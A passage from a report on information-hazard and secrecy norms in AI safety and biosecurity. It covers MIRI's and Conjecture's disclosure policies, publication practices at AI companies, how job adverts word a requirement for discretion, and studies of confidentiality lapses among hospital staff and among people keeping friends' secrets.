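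The policy was also meant to help researchers think. They reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked out, and that they thought more freely when they knew nothing they said would be shared outside the room. Under the new default, they could explore an idea first and decide later whether to publish it. This is an advantage over a rule that makes each person judge the danger before speaking to a colleague, although the evidence for it comes from MIRI staff's reports about themselves.

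MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and assessing researchers, raising money, and getting useful outside criticism would all be harder, and people elsewhere would lose the benefit of MIRI's insights. It planned to work on the recruitment problem and accept most of the other drawbacks in full.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main research the policy protected had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He did not blame secrecy, and there is no open version of the project to compare it with. Secrecy did make the failure less useful to other groups, which could spend years on the same dead end. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a forum post, complains that for some areas of research nobody outside really knows what MIRI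 tried, or why it did or didn't work.

The most detailed later account comes from Thomas Kwa, who worked with MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023 on a small team that Soares mentored. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), an online dialogue, he said the team could share its own ideas as it saw fit but needed approval to share Soares's. This rule was hard to apply because the purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing an insight, the team would have had to discuss at length which earlier ideas had led to it, so they had little incentive to share anything.

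Kwa thought the team had been too cautious. When it eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Soares also kept most of his specific ideas from the team because they were close to capability insights. Kwa attributed the disappointing results to other factors besides secrecy, including the team's inexperience and the difficulty of communicating with Soares.

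He later made a very rough estimate of how much the caution had reduced the risk. He gave a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking would help someone build more powerful AI. If it would, he put the chance of it spreading to AI companies at 50% if the team talked to many people and 15% if the team was careful. By these estimates, caution cut the chance of harm from 7.5% to a little over 2%. Whether that was worth a year of weak feedback depends on how bad the harm would have been, which he did not estimate.

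Soares remembered the terms differently. He said that the team was supposed to follow the judgment of one of its members, Vivek Hebbar, about what to keep confidential, not Soares's, and that perhaps not everyone had been told this. A written list like Conjecture's would have made the misunderstanding less likely.

Some complaints about secrecy at MIRI predate the policy. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, by a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, describes an instruction not to ask colleagues what they were working on, in case someone had to reveal that they had a secret project. Staff were to go instead to an executive, who could connect people with similar interests. One reader called this nuts in an organisation whose members supposedly all understood the danger. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies routinely limit what insiders know, because even trustworthy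 people sometimes slip. Limiting access does contain slips, but a small group trying to solve a problem that nobody understands loses more when its members can't discuss their work than a large group doing routine work does.

Outsiders may also attribute an organisation's silence to secrecy when it has other causes. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked for a fuller record of its output. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not why the institute didn't publish exhaustive lists of its outputs and spending. When an organisation publishes neither its dangerous results nor its disappointing ones, outsiders can't easily tell them apart. A researcher whom MIRI funded accepted that outsiders could fairly judge such groups by their public work alone.

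### When only someone else thinks it is dangerous

The rules at Conjecture and MIRI apply to people who joined those organisations. Researchers also share information in informal conversations, often with people from other organisations who have very different views of what is dangerous. Thane Ruthenis proposed a rule for these conversations in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (2023). Ruthenis uses "exfohazard" to mean information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous if widely known, such as a capability insight.

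Ruthenis argued that if a colleague tells you an idea and worries that it is dangerous, you should not pass it on, even if you think it is trivial or wrong, because nobody can be sure whose view of AI risk is roughly correct. If everyone repeats whatever seems harmless to them, the truly dangerous ideas will get out, or people will stop talking to anyone who disagrees with them.

A stranger could abuse such a rule by declaring that birds are a dangerous subject. Ruthenis therefore added an exception for anything you already knew or later discover for yourself. With this exception, telling you a secret doesn't make you any more likely to spread it.

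One reader objected that the rule seemed to let the most cautious person in the field decide for everyone. The reader asked whether you must keep quiet about research Alice describes to you if Bob, who has nothing to do with it, considers it dangerous. Ruthenis said no, because only the view of the person who told you, in this case Alice, counts. The reader accepted this and restated the rule more exactly: if you learn something from a person who thinks it dangerous, you must tell nobody until the date when you would have known it without hearing it from such a person.

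This answers the objection about Bob, but the most cautious person can still bind everyone they talk to. The exact version also requires people to judge when they would have found an idea without help, which most people can't do reliably. Ruthenis saw that a hint might steer someone's research toward an idea they then wrongly believed they had found alone. Kwa's team had the same difficulty separating its own insights from Soares's.

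The rule works best as a courtesy between researchers who might otherwise not talk. It works poorly when the secret is a danger that someone needs to fix. If a colleague tells you that a company's monitoring doesn't work, and thinks this is too dangerous to repeat, "tell nobody" would stop you from telling even a regulator who could keep it confidential.

### Publishing interpretability research

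Interpretability researchers have had to apply these ideas to their whole field. In the 2023 essay *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether the field's findings might improve AI faster than they make it safe.

A finding from safety research had already helped to improve AI. Anthropic's researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In 2022 a team led from Stanford University used a test based on this finding to help design a new kind of language model that could process long texts with less computation. This shows that safety research can advance AI capabilities, but not that the effect is important, since the standard design remained dominant and the Stanford team might have devised a similar test anyway.

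Hobbhahn and Chan thought no single publication rule would suit every finding. They recommended publishing work widely if it had little potential to improve AI capabilities, and showing riskier work to a few trusted people first. In the same year, Soares supported interpretability research but urged anyone who came to understand AI well enough to advance it significantly to keep their work closed.

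The case for openness is that interpretability is useful only if the people who build AI systems adopt it, and that a young field needs outsiders to find its mistakes. A researcher who follows Hobbhahn and Chan has to estimate a finding's effect on both safety and capabilities before deciding whom to share it with. Soares's advice is harder to follow because it depends on recognising when understanding becomes dangerous, and the people closest to the work have the most reason to want to publish it.

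### Guidance for biosecurity discussions

Newcomers to biosecurity can do harm before they have any findings, simply by sitting in a group and thinking of new ways to cause a pandemic. Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian, who later helped to write the DNA-screening study with tiered access, wrote advice for such groups. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, a version adapted for an introductory course, make six recommendations:

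- Don't brainstorm new ways to cause harm with biology.
- Use well-known historical examples when discussing threats.
- Concentrate on defences that work against many threats, such as better protective equipment.
- Consult others before taking significant action, such as publishing a blog post.
- Step in kindly if a discussion becomes dangerous.
- Ask for help.

They illustrate the harm of early disclosure with a calculation they admit is contrived. Suppose one weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and will become widely known in 10 years anyway. Revealing it today lengthens the world's exposure by half, from 20 years to 30. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. That would be right if the design had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. But if it accounts for 5% of a total risk of, say, 2%, disclosure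 raises the total only to 2.05%. If the catastrophe killed a billion people, that increase would still mean 500,000 expected deaths.

Much of the guidance is about how to respond when a conversation becomes worrying. A worried participant can interrupt, ask whether a historical example would serve as well, or change the subject without explaining why, since an explanation might draw attention to the hazard. Sometimes it is better to speak to the person afterwards or to do nothing. A list of forbidden topics wouldn't teach these skills. The guidance also lists subjects that seem safe, including the mousepox, H5N1 and horsepox papers, so that beginners don't become afraid of every topic.

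Bakerlee and Alexanian invite people to consult them, and Bakerlee accepts anonymous messages. Anyone who writes must leave out the hazardous details, which they can discuss later through a safer channel. They mention that Alexanian doesn't make grants in the field, which is useful to know because a beginner may not want to admit a mistake to someone who could later decide on their funding.

They agree that caution can stunt thinking and that this effect is "awful". They defend the advice on the grounds that it is for beginners, who can rarely do much with a specific threat. The case for caution is weaker for someone well placed to develop a countermeasure. They were also fairly comfortable with published tests of whether AI models help with biological attacks, because those tests had concentrated on known methods and could lead developers to improve their safeguards.

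### Complaints about excessive silence

Others thought people in biosecurity already shared far too little. In their essay *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish described how someone could end a discussion by saying "Info hazard!" without giving reasons, because the reasons might be hazardous too. They warned that people would then take their discussions to places with no rules.

A 2023 forum post subtitled *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* complained that senior people in effective altruism's biosecurity community disagreed about what was hazardous, and that junior people could not learn from them because even an explanation might reveal too much. As a result, it said, beginners deferred to a few busy experts, especially staff at the funder Open Philanthropy, and kept to a short list of approved projects.

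The post uses stockpiles of protective equipment as an example. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each, not including storage. They would last about five years. A government considering that expense will want to know which diseases ordinary masks can't stop. Advocates who won't discuss the threat in detail can't answer, and officials may begin to distrust them.

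The post proposes a manual on what counts as hazardous, a hotline that newcomers could text for advice, and an online forum with controlled membership. It calls Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance a good start on the manual, and their offer to answer questions resembles a small hotline. But two volunteers can't replace a service with regular hours, and their guidance covers group discussions, not blog posts or chatbot conversations. In October 2025 the research organisation RAND published a fuller toolkit by Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, because institutions still lacked clear guidance they could act on.

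Experts disagree about how freely to share information, and a manual can't change that. When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked biosecurity experts about it for its *Anonymous answers* series, one advised sharing information more widely, though responsibly, and another advised disclosing it publicly only when absolutely necessary. A newcomer who texted a hotline might get a different answer depending on who was on duty. That would still be better than guessing alone, and a record of the answers would show where the experts disagree.

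The head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, an organisation that advises donors, replied to the 2023 post that they thought hazardous information was only one of several reasons for the field's silence. Effective Giving also kept quiet because writing things up takes time, and because it worried about its relationships with donors and its public image. They considered these obstacles easier to overcome. A rule about hazardous information can't remove these other reasons for silence, and people may use it as a respectable excuse for not sharing.

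### Publication at the large AI companies

The large AI companies have many more secrets than these communities and much stronger commercial reasons to keep them. Even so, they have often framed their publication policies in terms of safety.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive writing. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers at Brown University had published a copy of similar size, built with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. The delay gave outsiders time to study smaller versions, but it could not have long prevented a determined group from building a comparable model.

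OpenAI published less about its models as it turned them into products. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected safety to become more important. Anthropic said the same year that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. Conjecture asks for this kind of restraint, which also protects Anthropic's business.

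Google DeepMind had been known for publishing a lot of research, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had made publication harder. It now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Some said the company was especially reluctant to publish ideas that rivals could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad beside others. A six-month delay may give the company time to bring a product to market first, though it does little to make a dangerous method safe.

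By 2026 the leading companies were publishing a good deal about risk, partly because California's SB 53 required it, but much less about their methods. Anthropic withholds model architectures even from METR's embedded evaluators. This roughly resembles the division that Christiano's case for sharing supports, in which companies publish test results and keep training methods private, although companies still decide much of what outsiders learn from the tests.

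Commercial secrecy therefore now does much to keep capability insights from spreading. It is probably more effective than a norm among researchers, because a company can enforce it with contracts, access controls and lawsuits. A researcher at a large company who finds a better training method will usually have to keep it confidential, whether or not they think it is dangerous.

Commercial secrecy sometimes protects the wrong things. A company has no commercial reason to hide a dangerous method that is useless to rivals, but it has a strong one to hide evidence that its safeguards fail. It also wants to advertise what its models can do, which shows competitors what is possible. And it stops protecting an idea once publishing it would benefit the company, for instance by attracting new staff. Conjecture's policy excludes reputational matters, which is valuable because employees who know this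 can't honestly use the policy to hide a bad test result.

### What the rules share and where they conflict

The table compares what each rule asks of an individual.

| Rule | Normal starting point | Whom to ask | What the individual still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Secret, if a project could conceivably advance capabilities | The project leader or coordinator | Whether an idea belongs to a secret project |
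| MIRI | Undisclosed | The organisation, which must decide to release a result | Which ideas came from someone else, on Kwa's account |
| Ruthenis | Keep what others told you as dangerous | The person who told you | Whether you would have found it anyway |
| Hobbhahn and Chan | Publish, unless the work could do much for capabilities | A few trusted people | How the finding affects safety and capabilities |
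| Bakerlee and Alexanian | Avoid new threats, and talk freely about well-known ones | A more experienced person | When to interrupt and when to let a remark pass |
| Google DeepMind, as reported | Delay strategic papers | Several colleagues | Whether a paper is worth the effort of getting approval |

All of these norms include asking before sharing, because the person who holds the information is often badly placed to judge it alone. Most also rely on labels, so that colleagues don't have to guess whether a remark is sensitive. The more practical ones name a person to consult. This may be the easiest part for another organisation to copy, since it requires only someone who answers messages and has the authority to decide, not agreement about what is hazardous.

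The rules conflict over whether to admit that a secret exists. Conjecture wants its staff to be open about having a secrecy policy when asked directly, but its informal advice is usually to change the subject. Bakerlee and Alexanian also allow people to do this without saying why. An embedded evaluator who changed the subject when talking to a company's safety lead could seem evasive, and the next evaluator might get less access.

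Conjecture's process and Ruthenis's rule also conflict over whose opinion counts. Suppose an engineer at Conjecture hears an idea from a friend who thinks it is dangerous, and the coordinator decides the company can publish it. Conjecture's process would allow publication if the team and the trusted outsiders agreed, but Ruthenis's rule would not, because the friend has not agreed. The engineer could avoid the problem by asking the friend at the start who else may be told.

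The most serious gap in these norms is how to handle dangers that the person in charge would rather ignore. Conjecture has a procedure for when its chief executive leaks a secret, but none for when the chief executive wrongly withholds information. None of the community rules explains when a member should bypass the coordinator and report to a regulator. An AI company that copied these rules would have to add a way to report such dangers, and tell its staff in writing that using it does not count as a leak.

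## Discretion as a requirement in job adverts and career advice

Applicants to organisations with rules like Conjecture's have to learn from career advice and job adverts that the work calls for discretion. Some of these sources mention it, but usually in only a few words.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours' *New article* (2018) announced a guide to accidental harm, arguing that careless people can do the most damage on important problems that few others work on, which are the problems the organisation recommends. The guide, *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, lists "fragile" fields, including those where spreading sensitive information can cause harm. It suggests that AI policy and strategy might be the riskiest area of all.

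The guide treats indiscretion mainly as a beginner's mistake. In its example, a newcomer who wants politicians to act publicises a technology that someone could use as a weapon, creating an attention hazard. Newcomers often can't tell which information is most sensitive, so they can cause harm despite good intentions. The guide generally recommends working in a field for one to three years, ideally under supervision at an established organisation, before taking on independent or higher-stakes projects.

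It also advises people to discuss a risky project with others in the field, and to drop it if a significant minority expects serious harm. This is a compromise between a majority vote and a veto. In the earlier model of ten people with independent errors, about 80% of disclosures worth +1 go ahead if it takes three objections to stop one, compared with 18% when anyone can veto. The three-objection rule also stops almost all disclosures worth −1.

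In September 2026, the guidance on personal fit in 80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* covered science, manufacturing, sales, policy and communication, but did not mention information hazards or discretion. The closest it came was saying that people in policy may need to be able to get a security clearance. Much of the work the page describes, such as producing better protective equipment, probably involves few dangerous secrets. But the page also encourages people to make videos and podcasts about pandemics, and they would benefit from a warning about attention hazards.

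Two 80,000 Hours articles on information security careers leave discretion out of their signs of a good fit, even though people who secure sensitive files may be able to read them. Jarrah Bloomfield's career review describes protecting harmful genetic sequences and powerful AI technology from theft. The signs it lists are a knack for figuring out how computer systems work and enjoyment of thinking about security. *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* likewise asks for some technical knack and a liking for the work.

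Bloomfield relies more on practices that stop one slip from becoming a serious breach, and illustrates the need for them with an example from 2016. John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email warning him to change his password. His office was suspicious and asked the campaign's IT staff, one of whom replied that the email was "legitimate". The staff member later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Someone clicked the link, and Russian hackers obtained about 60,000 emails. Podesta's office had been right to ask an expert, but the check failed because of a typing error.

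### How employers word the requirement

The ten adverts in the next table come from four employers and were online in 2025 or 2026. They turned up in a search for phrases such as "discretion", "sensitive information" and "security clearance", so they show how employers word the requirement but not how often they include it. None is from METR, Apollo Research or the American government's AI centre, and none is for an interpretability researcher.

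OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* would lead tests of how people could misuse its models to cause biological harm. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* would study AI's hacking abilities and build defences. Its *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)* would build systems to detect biological and chemical threats, and another advertised role would investigate them.

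SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wanted specialists to assess worrying genetic sequences and respond to outbreaks (*Genomic Biosecurity Scientist* and *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response*). It also wanted administrative staff (*Operations Manager* and *Operations Associate/Specialist*). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recruited chemists and biologists through *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* and *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models*.

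| Job | Wording | Clearance | How the employer will judge discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology red-teamer, OpenAI | "excellent judgment when handling sensitive biological information" | None mentioned | Not explained, though there is a background check |
| Cyber red-teamer, Anthropic | "sensitive projects that require discretion and integrity" | None mentioned | Not explained |
| Biology and chemistry researcher, Anthropic | "work with sensitive information while maintaining appropriate security protocols" | None mentioned | Not explained |
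| Threat investigator, Anthropic | Prefers experience in settings that handle sensitive biological information | Unknown | Unknown |
| Genomic scientist, SecureBio | Comfortable handling confidential and sensitive information "with discretion" | Unknown | Unknown |
| Head of response, SecureBio | "Strong judgment and discretion, particularly in situations involving ambiguity and serious risk" | Unknown | Unknown |
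| Operations manager, SecureBio | "Discreet & trustworthy with confidential or sensitive information" | Unknown | Unknown |
| Operations associate, SecureBio | The same | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chemistry and biology team, AISI | Makes the appointment conditional on clearance | Developed Vetting, which AISI sponsors | Government vetting |
| Biology and chemistry researcher, AISI | Accepts only people who can meet the vetting criteria | Developed Vetting | Government vetting |

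AISI is the only one of the four that clearly explains how it will check whom it can trust, and its vetting covers much more than discretion. A legal notice in OpenAI's advert links criminal history to the duty of confidentiality, but its background check is a weaker guide because a clean record doesn't show that a biologist can recognise a hazardous result.

The adverts also use similar terms for different requirements. SecureBio wants its operations staff to keep information private, while its head of response needs judgment in uncertain situations. Anthropic's cyber red-teamer has to be discreet but also produce demonstrations that inform policymakers and the public, so discretion in that job can't simply mean silence. The wording in the table doesn't mention reporting a danger or admitting a mistake.

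Vague wording may discourage careful applicants more than careless ones. 80,000 Hours expects its warnings about accidental harm to have the most effect on cautious people, who need them least. A careful biologist who remembers one slip may not apply to an employer that wants "excellent judgment", while a careless one may assume the phrase describes them. Anthropic's biology and chemistry advert tells people not to rule themselves out if they lack some of the qualifications, but it is unclear whether this covers handling sensitive information as well as programming.

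An employer could describe specific duties in a job advert instead of asking for discretion. For example, the advert might explain that the person hired will see unpublished test results, must ask a named colleague before discussing them outside the team, and must report any slip the same day. Applicants could judge whether they would do these things much more easily than whether they are discreet.

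### Which roles warrant the requirement

Requiring discretion makes most sense when severity and dependence are both high. Severity is how much harm would follow if the most sensitive information the person needs for the job got out. Dependence is how much safety relies on that person because nobody else would prevent or catch a mistake. If severity is high but dependence is low, employers can rely more on supervision. If severity is low, an ordinary confidentiality agreement will usually be enough.

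The first factor follows 80,000 Hours' advice to use more vetting, expertise and caution as the stakes rise. An example shows why the second matters. Suppose a careless employee has a 20% chance of a serious lapse in a year and a careful one has a 1% chance. If a reviewer catches nine in ten lapses, the chances fall to 2% and 0.1%, so choosing the careful person lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points instead of 19. But if half of the careless person's lapses happen in conversation, where a reviewer can't catch them, that person's chance of a serious lapse falls only to about 11%.

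The rule gives different results for four roles.

| Role | Severity | Dependence on one person | What to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology red-teamer | High | High | Discretion, as a condition of hiring |
| Interpretability researcher | Usually low, sometimes high | Medium | Willingness to ask before sharing |
| Operations manager | Low, unless they control access to dangerous files | High in a small organisation | Confidentiality and care with procedures |
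| Policy communicator | Low, if the employer limits what they learn | Medium | Judgment about audiences |

The need for discretion is clearest for OpenAI's biology red-teamer. Attackers may have trouble developing ideas, as Crawford and colleagues point out, so a specialist's new idea for an attack could help them a great deal. The red-teamer would also do the final review of biological risk in outside researchers' reports before the company rewards those researchers. Colleagues without a biology background may not notice if this person misjudges a report by repeating something dangerous or dismissing a real weakness. A second biologist would reduce the dependence on one person, but both would still need good judgment.

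Most interpretability findings won't help anyone build a much stronger model. A company can review papers before they come out, but the researcher may be the only person who could recognise a finding that would help, and may mention it in a job interview or over lunch. An employer can reasonably insist that its researchers ask before sharing a finding they are unsure about. It has less reason to reject someone for favouring open publication, unless the job involves secret model designs.

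An operations manager typically knows about salaries, contracts and travel plans. A leak of these could hurt colleagues or embarrass the organisation, but it wouldn't help anyone make a pathogen. The job becomes much more sensitive if the same person decides who can open the research files, as may happen in a small organisation. That person needs to follow access procedures carefully, but doesn't need to judge which virus papers are hazardous. The organisation can limit the harm this person could cause by not letting administrators read the files.

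Policy communicators have to share information, so a very secretive person would do the job badly. The holder of Frontier Model Forum's *AI Biosecurity Manager* post, for example, would draft briefs for publication, talk to experts at member companies and take part in outside events. Communicators also need to judge what to tell each audience. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours would give national security professionals factual detail, but might leave misuse out of a talk to the general public. If the employer gives communicators only information already approved for outsiders, a slip will do little harm, though they can still frame that information in a way that attracts the wrong attention.

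### Objections to the requirement

Employers can more easily trust a friend to be discreet than a stranger. They may also trust people who resemble them, so requiring discretion could favour insiders. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours complained that biosecurity relied too much on small groups of people with similar backgrounds. This expert had met researchers outside effective altruism who worried that others might misuse their work but struggled to enter the field because they didn't know the right people. These researchers had recognised a hazard on their own, which is part of what an employer wants.

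An employer can reduce this bias by asking every candidate about the same published case, such as the horsepox paper, and assessing how they would decide and whom they would consult. It is much less certain that the answers predict what people do. Clearances replace personal acquaintance with formal rules, but those rules exclude people too. Vetting for one advertised AISI job is largely restricted to UK nationals, and the other job requires five years' residence in the last ten. A biologist who has just moved to Britain therefore can't get either job, however discreet they are.

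The requirement could also reward conformity. Another expert told 80,000 Hours that a few people in biosecurity had gained a great deal of power by using concerns about hazardous information, and that they made too many mistakes on other subjects to deserve so much trust. If such people decide who counts as discreet, they may reject a candidate who thinks the field is too secretive. Managers at an AI company might likewise use the requirement against a critic of the company, as some people suspect happened in the OpenAI dismissals of 2026.

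People's opinions about secrecy are a poor test of their discretion. The expert who made this complaint thought many of the secrets people told them weren't worth keeping, but kept them anyway to be cooperative and trustworthy. An interviewer who wants to know whether a candidate is discreet should therefore ask what the candidate would do with a secret they considered pointless. The interviewer should also ask when the candidate would raise a concern with someone above their manager, because discretion includes being willing to do so in some cases.

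Some jobs require openness. Academics have to publish, and advocates have to explain a danger before a government will pay to reduce it. One government expert told 80,000 Hours that academics struggle with sensitive information because they lack a safe way to pass it to people who can act on it. Another described companies that must decide whether a DNA order is dangerous when the government gives them only some of the sequences it considers harmful. In that case, too much caution about whom to trust with the sequences makes screening less effective.

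These examples are a good reason to apply the requirement to particular tasks instead of whole fields. An academic can help design a test without seeing the most dangerous results, and an advocate can work from a summary. Someone who checks DNA orders needs the dangerous sequences, or software that contains them, so excluding that person isn't a solution. If a job needs both full access and full freedom to publish, the employer has to give up one of them, and some good candidates will decline.

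The hardest objection to answer is that an employer may look for discreet people instead of building the controls it needs. Adding "discretion" to an advert takes little effort, whereas separating a company's code into restricted projects takes engineers' time. An employer that has hired trustworthy people may also feel safe enough to delay this work. The two-factor rule helps only if the employer first tries to lower both factors, by limiting what each person learns and having someone check what they send out. Any remaining risk, mostly in conversation and in decisions only a specialist can make, is a fair reason to select for discretion.

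### If an applicant tends to overshare

People who call themselves oversharers may only mean that they tell colleagues too much about their own love lives. It matters more how they have handled information that somebody else asked them to keep private, and why. Conjecture warned that most people are bad at predicting their own behaviour, so an applicant should think about past occasions and perhaps ask a former colleague.

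What could prevent another lapse depends on why the first one happened. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours thought that nobody should share hazardous information to look smarter, more important or provocative. An applicant who has often told secrets to impress people should take this seriously, because dangerous knowledge is impressive and they will often be tempted to share it. Someone who didn't realise that a document was private may do well in a team that labels its documents. Someone who talks because they find secrets stressful may need a colleague they can discuss the work with.

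An applicant who has repeatedly broken explicit promises of secrecy should probably not become a biology red-teamer now, or take another job where both severity and dependence are high. They can still work in AI safety or biosecurity, for example by developing better respirators or studying AI models that anyone can download, though even there they might come across something sensitive. A single slip is much weaker evidence against an applicant, especially if they reported it quickly.

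Before accepting a sensitive job, an applicant can ask what they will learn, who will check what they share, and whom they can consult when they are unsure. The answers will help them judge how much the job depends on their own restraint. The applicant can also tell the employer which situations they find difficult, so that the employer can limit their access at first or have someone review their work.

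## How often professionals disclose, and whether experts agree on what is hazardous

An applicant who remembers letting a secret slip may be fairly ordinary. Researchers have counted confidentiality lapses among hospital staff, asked people how often they repeat what friends confide, and surveyed biologists about holding back their own work. They have also asked experts to rate how dangerous the same projects are. Whether those experts agree matters to employers, because it is hard to mark a candidate's judgment as wrong if experts disagree about what is right.

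### Talk in hospitals

Hospital staff have a clear duty to protect patients' information, so their conversations show how well people keep a rule they already know. In *Elevator talk*, Ubel, Zell and colleagues (1995) report that four observers rode the lifts of five American hospitals and listened. The observers made 259 one-way trips that offered a chance for conversation, and heard 39 inappropriate comments on 36 of them (13.9%).

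Only 18 of the comments breached a patient's confidentiality, so at most 7% of rides included a breach. In ten others, clinicians raised doubts about their own ability or wish to give good care. The rest mostly criticised the hospital's care or insulted patients and their families.

Some of these comments were also failures of discretion because they raised possible safety concerns in front of the wrong people. *Comments heard in elevators troubling*, a 1996 trade report on the study, quotes one: "He must have been on drugs last night. He couldn't even read a chart." If the speaker was serious, somebody responsible for patient safety needed to know. Saying it in an elevator alarmed anyone listening without protecting patients.

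The observers counted rides, not people, so the study can't show whether many employees occasionally disclosed something they shouldn't have or a few did so constantly. Lifts also put chatting colleagues next to strangers, which makes them one of the worst places in a hospital for such disclosures.

*Confidentiality breaches in clinical practice* (Beltran-Aroca, Girela-Lopez and colleagues, 2016) covered much more of a hospital's work. The researchers trained 99 medical students to record breaches during placements at a 1,197-bed Spanish hospital over four academic years. The students agreed to keep the study confidential so that staff would behave normally. They recorded 520 breaches in 33,157 hours, about one every 62.5 hours. At that rate, a student who spent 1,700 hours a year on the wards would see about 27 breaches a year.

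In more than half of the breaches, staff looked up the details of a patient whose care they were not involved in, or disclosed a patient's details to uninvolved colleagues or outsiders. About a third involved poorly guarded records. Beltran-Aroca and colleagues thought most breaches were unintentional, but classed 56% as severe, using a broad definition that included disclosure to any colleague who was not treating the patient.

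The students could record only the breaches they saw and recognised, so they probably missed some. But each student might have been watching several people at once, so the rate per employee could be well below one breach in 62.5 hours.

Some lapses are due more to the building than to the staff. *Keeping medical information safe and confidential*, an interview study of Israeli physicians, quotes one doctor who named the ward round as the main obstacle to privacy, because the patient in the next bed hears everything. The Spanish study attributed only 11% of breaches to the hospital's facilities or organisation. Doctors may prefer to blame the building, but students may also overlook ward rounds because they are so routine.

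### How often people repeat a secret

Salerno and Slepian (2022), in *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets*, asked 152 people online about 20 kinds of secret, from theft to planning a surprise. Participants said whether anyone they knew had ever confided each kind to them, and whether they had told anyone else. They reported 1,843 confided secrets and had passed on 475 of them, or 26%. In a similar survey of 150 people, which also included secrets they had learned in other ways, participants had passed on 30%.

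These percentages depend on people's memory and honesty, and cover no fixed period. Someone who had heard three friends confess to using drugs would have ticked that box only once. The surveys also didn't ask whom people told, so confiding in a spouse counted the same as telling the whole office. Some of these disclosures may have been right. Of the participants who knew that someone had physically harmed themselves, 30% told another person, perhaps to get help.

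Anger was one predictor of disclosure. In an experiment about an imaginary friend's secret, 34% of people said they would reveal it if they considered it morally wrong, compared with 14% if they did not. With real confided secrets, people who felt more outrage were more likely to think exposure was a fair punishment, and people who thought it was fair were more likely to have told someone. But the wrongness of the behaviour had no clear overall effect on whether they told. Salerno and Slepian suggest people may also feel a stronger duty to protect a friend who has confided something serious.

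An employee who discovers misconduct may feel the same anger, with good reason, but wanting to punish the company is a poor way to decide who should have the information. A regulator may be better able to make the company repair a safeguard than a journalist who can embarrass it.

Another of the experiments presented 180 people with seven situations, each described either as a secret or simply as something they had learned. They chose to tell at least one person 41% of the time when the situation was described as a secret and 55% of the time when it wasn't. This gives some reason to label sensitive information but little reason to rely on the label alone, though the choices were hypothetical ones about friends, with no employer or contract involved.

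In *The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets*, Slepian and Greenaway (2018) found that people conceal a secret more and feel more burdened by it when it overlaps with their own social circle. This fits Conjecture's worry about staff who socialise mostly with colleagues.

George Mason University (2024) describes research by Hart and three colleagues, who began with 332 posts from an online forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. They found that revealing someone else's secret often makes a person look bad, even to observers who say it was the right thing to do. A hiring panel could react the same way to a candidate who had rightly reported a danger.

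### What carries over to AI work

An AI company can't use these rates to predict its own leaks. Hospital staff handle new confidential facts all day, so they have many chances to slip. An AI evaluator may hold only a few important secrets, but leaking one could do far more damage.

The listeners also differ. Anyone in a lift can understand that a neighbour has cancer, but few people could use an AI researcher's remark about a training method. That remark is probably riskier at a conference dinner, where other guests may work for rivals, than in a hospital lift. It is also easier to recognise that a patient's diagnosis is private than that a safety result contains a capability insight.

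The 26% figure is even further from AI work, since it concerns friends' private lives. It also isn't a yearly rate, so it can't be used in the earlier formula for leaks. It is still some evidence against the idea that nearly everyone keeps nearly every secret, at least when their jobs don't depend on it.

The hospital studies support the more modest conclusion that a professional duty of confidentiality doesn't stop people from talking carelessly at work. A company should expect some lapses from well-meaning staff and give them private places to talk.

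### Biologists who hold back their own work

The largest survey here on withholding research is the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), carried out with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). In 2007 the AAAS emailed 10,000 of its life sciences members. Of these, 1,570 (about 16%) completed the questionnaire and another 384 answered part of it.

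Of the 1,744 respondents who answered a question about their own behaviour, 260 (15%) had changed it because they feared someone might misuse their research for bioterrorism. The table lists some of the changes, from the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*. Respondents could choose more than one.

| Change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about their research | 156 | 9% |
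| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

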